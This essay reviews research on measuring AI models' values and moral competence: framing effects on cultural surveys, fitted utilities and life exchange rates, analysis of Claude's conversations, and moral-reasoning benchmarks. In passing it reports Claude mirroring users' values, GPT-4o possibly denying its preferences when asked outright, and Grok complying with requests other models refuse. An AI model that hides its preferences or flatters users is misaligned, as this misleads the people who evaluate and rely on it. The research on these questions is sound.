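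Changes in presentation often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, so a respondent who moved one answer in three by one step, always in the same direction, would shift by about as much. Khan and colleagues chose these changes because people's answers also depend on how a survey presents its options. They compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts that the same changes cause in people, so the result shows that the surveys are unreliable for models but not that people answer more consistently.

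A second experiment used cover letters instead of direct questions. GPT-4o rewrote letters for technology jobs into two versions with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The tones came from six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. The five models then rated 100 pairs for each dimension. Khan and colleagues varied the model's role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) and whether it had to give reasons before its rating. A larger figure in the table means that the change affected the ratings more. The two columns use different statistics, so figures can be compared only within a column.

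| Cultural dimension | Change of role | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.293 | 0.178 (not significant) |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.064 (not significant) | 0.487 |
| Long- or short-term outlook | 0.367 | 0.770 |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.088 (not significant) | 0.283 |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.106 (not significant) | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | 0.338 | 0.298 (not significant) |

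Some of the shifts are large, but having to give reasons is a meaningful change for a language model, because writing them out gives it more computation, so an evaluator could treat the reasoned rating as the better one. A hiring manager and a job applicant might also reasonably want different things from a letter. The models were steadiest about unequal power.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and the country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Optimising the prompt on half the questions reduced this to 1.94 times. The researchers concluded that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's views than a model is. However, each country's figures combine many respondents, and a single French person would probably also be further from the French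 average than the German average is. *Randomness, Not Representation* does not include that comparison. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different failure, in which the models' answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale.

If half a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, its average answer is the same as that of a model that always answers "neutral". Johnson therefore compares the spread of answers. Her World Values Benchmark puts each survey question to a model in several wordings, records the probability of each answer, averages the results and measures how far they are from the answers people gave in each country. She tried it on PaLM, a Google model from 2022. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest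 from those from the Netherlands. This is hard to reconcile with earlier findings, which Khan and colleagues cite, that models lean towards the values of rich Western countries. A single question about an old model can't overturn those findings, but it shows that a general label such as "Western" can mislead.

Surveys of moral attitudes have a similar problem. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered consistently within each human questionnaire they took, but their results on one hardly predicted their results on another. Psychologists would expect a person's results to be related across questionnaires, because they assume the same convictions lie behind them.

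### Starting from the system

Some researchers have tried to derive a model's values from its own output. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) relied on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people invent words for the differences between people that matter to them. Psychologists used this idea to find the main dimensions of human personality. They asked people to rate themselves on words such as "talkative" and "careful", then used factor analysis to find groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. Biedma and colleagues had more than 30 models produce words for their values and analysed those words. They found three dimensions, Competence, Character and Integrity, and concluded that models have a structured but nonhuman value system.

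The vocabulary also brings human categories into the test. The lexical hypothesis is plausible for people because they coined the words to describe one another, but language models did not coin theirs. If models differed in a way that people had never noticed, there would be no word for the difference, and the method would miss it unless someone first trained a new word for it. The models also learnt from much of the same text, so 30 models are not like 30 independent respondents. Developers train assistants to be useful and honest, so it would be no surprise if the words they produced grouped under Competence and Integrity.

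*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) built a longer list of 123 values in a similar way and checked it against 512 real conversations between people and models. Every conversation involved at least six of the values, whereas Schwartz's ten human values covered only 93% of the conversations. But a list of 123 values will nearly always cover more than a list of ten, and the detector was probably too generous, since it found an average of 47.6 values per conversation, almost two-fifths of the list. The 93% is arguably more interesting, because it means that ten categories devised for people missed only about 36 conversations.

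Mazeika and colleagues inferred a model's preferences from its choices rather than asking it to describe them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and presented them in pairs. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. A model that picks A both times counts as indifferent between the two outcomes.

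The researchers then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), a measure of how much the system prefers it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistency:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, turns a difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the system should choose x 84% of the time. The preferences are coherent when the fitted numbers predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

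Among the 23 models tested, larger ones had more coherent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time. When the largest models answered freely, for example about which painting they would save from a fire, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

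Coherence alone doesn't show whose preferences these are. A model that had learnt a consistent picture of what people like would also avoid cyclic preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later, and GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to. GPT-4o has no use for money, so it most likely learnt the pattern from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that shared training data explains why models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger.

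Human categories also enter through the list of 500 outcomes, because the method can assign a utility only to outcomes that someone wrote down. If a system cared most about something not on the list, it would still look as coherent as any other, and the results would not show what it cared about.

The most widely discussed result concerns exchange rates. To compare numbers of lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

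U(N) = a · ln N + b

On a logarithmic curve for the value of saving N people, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. A comparison of the curves for different countries was used to calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Khan and colleagues suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 of the countries on a scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

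They take this as evidence that the forced choices produced the hierarchy, which may be too quick. Someone who says that all lives are equal, but picks the same nationality whenever she has to choose, has at least a consistent preference. Developers also train models to give the polite answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. But a preference that only breaks ties is much weaker than a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one. An experimenter could test which of these GPT-4o has by asking it to choose between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, with the neutral option available. If it saves the ten, the exchange rate is an artefact of the fitted curve. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment would be worth running on a current one.

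Researchers at Anthropic analysed hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations with Claude, according to IBM Think. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply to a subjective question. Using a language model to sort the values, they found 3,307 in Claude's replies and 2,483 in users' messages. "Helpfulness", "professionalism" and "transparency" were among the most common in Claude's replies.

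This method needs no questionnaire and no list of outcomes, but users choose the topics. Claude often expressed the same values as the person it was talking to, which might be agreement, politeness or imitation. The most informative conversations are those in which it strongly resisted a user's values, because mirroring can't explain them. These made up about 3% of more than 300,000 conversations, or about 9,000. The sorting still depends on human categories, because the labels are English words and the model that applied them learnt their meaning from people. If some consideration with no English name guided Claude's replies, the sorting model would have given it the nearest English label.

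### Testing moral competence

In tests of moral reasoning, the examiner's values determine how the candidate's values are marked. Early examples used tests designed for humans. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a test by the psychologist Georg Lind, which has two dilemmas with 12 statements each. The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of the stages through which people's moral thinking develops, but a language model has not had a childhood in which to go through them.

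In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with academics from several universities, published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, says that researchers had begun to credit models with moral expertise without having a test for it.

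Models' training data already includes the familiar dilemmas and commentary on them, so the researchers want new cases where a model can't easily guess the expected answer. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest because the family tree looks incestuous.

The second proposal is to vary the details of each case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, so the verdict should change when the party is added but not when the day of the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday. The evaluator needs both kinds of change, since a model that condemned every lie would fail only when the change was relevant. The wording and format should also vary. The roadmap cites a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question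 depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short open reply.

This is a good design, but somebody has to decide which details are relevant. It is safe to treat the day of the week as irrelevant to whether lying to a spouse is wrong, but an observant Jew may not light a stove on a Saturday. Haas and colleagues recognise that morality varies culturally and suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. That would make the choice of details fairer, but people would still be making it.

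Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also object to ready-made dilemmas, because what matters is usually obvious from the scenario. They score a model on identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for their relevance, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. Models outdid people without training in ethics on the standard cases, but several did worse than those people when the relevant features were buried among irrelevant ones. A real patient's letter is more like these harder cases, because it includes irrelevant details before it gets to the point.

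"Competence" may itself be too strong a word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models do not have moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It also raises the possibility that a model has no single moral standpoint, because it can answer from several incompatible ones. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

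Some researchers try to avoid needing a human baseline. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing whether a system's values have the right structure before anyone decides what those values should be. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checks five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, for one such property, transitivity. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness, it should put honesty above fairness. The method needs the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which excludes Claude and requires the researchers to switch off the models' reasoning. The models are therefore tested without reasoning, a setting few people would choose for a difficult moral decision.

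Transitivity is a demanding standard for people too. Someone may reasonably put honesty first in a courtroom and loyalty first at a deathbed, without having a fixed ranking. Testing for transitivity can expose confusion, but a model with bad values can still pass, for example if it always ranks obedience first, honesty second and human life third.

### Should different moral reasoning be marked wrong?

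Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that no answer key for morality is possible, because reasonable people disagree about moral questions even after careful thought. They propose that evaluators assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent, rather than whether it reaches the same verdict as a human panel.

May and his co-authors mention organ allocation as a decision that should not go to an untested model. Suppose one patient has waited six years for a kidney and another has waited two but would live longer with it. Doctors disagree about such cases, so a model that chose either patient for a reason that fits the facts would not be making a mistake. It would be making one if it got the waiting times wrong, overlooked that the second patient had withdrawn consent, or reversed its choice when the patients' names were swapped. The hospital could still reject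 a reasonable model as unsuitable if its priorities differed from the hospital's published policy, since patients are entitled to the rules they were told about. Rejecting the model for that reason is different from marking its reasoning wrong.

Benchmarks often blur this distinction. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tests how models reason about dilemmas and is designed to allow for more than one moral outlook. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that the models averaged 77.5% for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% for weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. The low figure might reflect poor reasoning or graders who expected trade-offs to be argued in a particular way. To find out which, different groups of qualified graders would have to mark the same answers.

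Sorting models into schools of ethical thought can mislabel them. Philosophy Bench, described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, uses 100 everyday dilemmas to place models between duty-based and outcome-based ethics. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty, while Grok 4.2 came out as the most outcome-based of the leading models. But Grok got that label by carrying out requests that other models refuse, with little moral reflection. A program that obeyed every instruction without considering outcomes would presumably get the same label. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers by majority vote, so some of the tested models were also graders.

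A moral reason that no person has offered is harder to grade than a position on which people reasonably disagree. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals was whether they can suffer, and graders using an answer key based on educated opinion at the time would probably have marked him down. Most strange reasons will turn out to be mistakes, but an examiner who rejects them all for being strange will also reject the occasional good one.

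*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert to judge a moral policy by whether its justification survives critical scrutiny. This could admit an unfamiliar reason, as long as the system can explain it. But a fluent system may defend a bad reason well. May notes that many ordinary people already prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, which might reflect better ethics or better prose. An examiner can partly guard against this by applying the reason to cases where it gives an unwelcome answer. If a model justifies its choice of who gets a kidney by waiting time, she can make the longest-waiting patient a convicted murderer, or the owner of the hospital, and see whether the model still chooses that patient.
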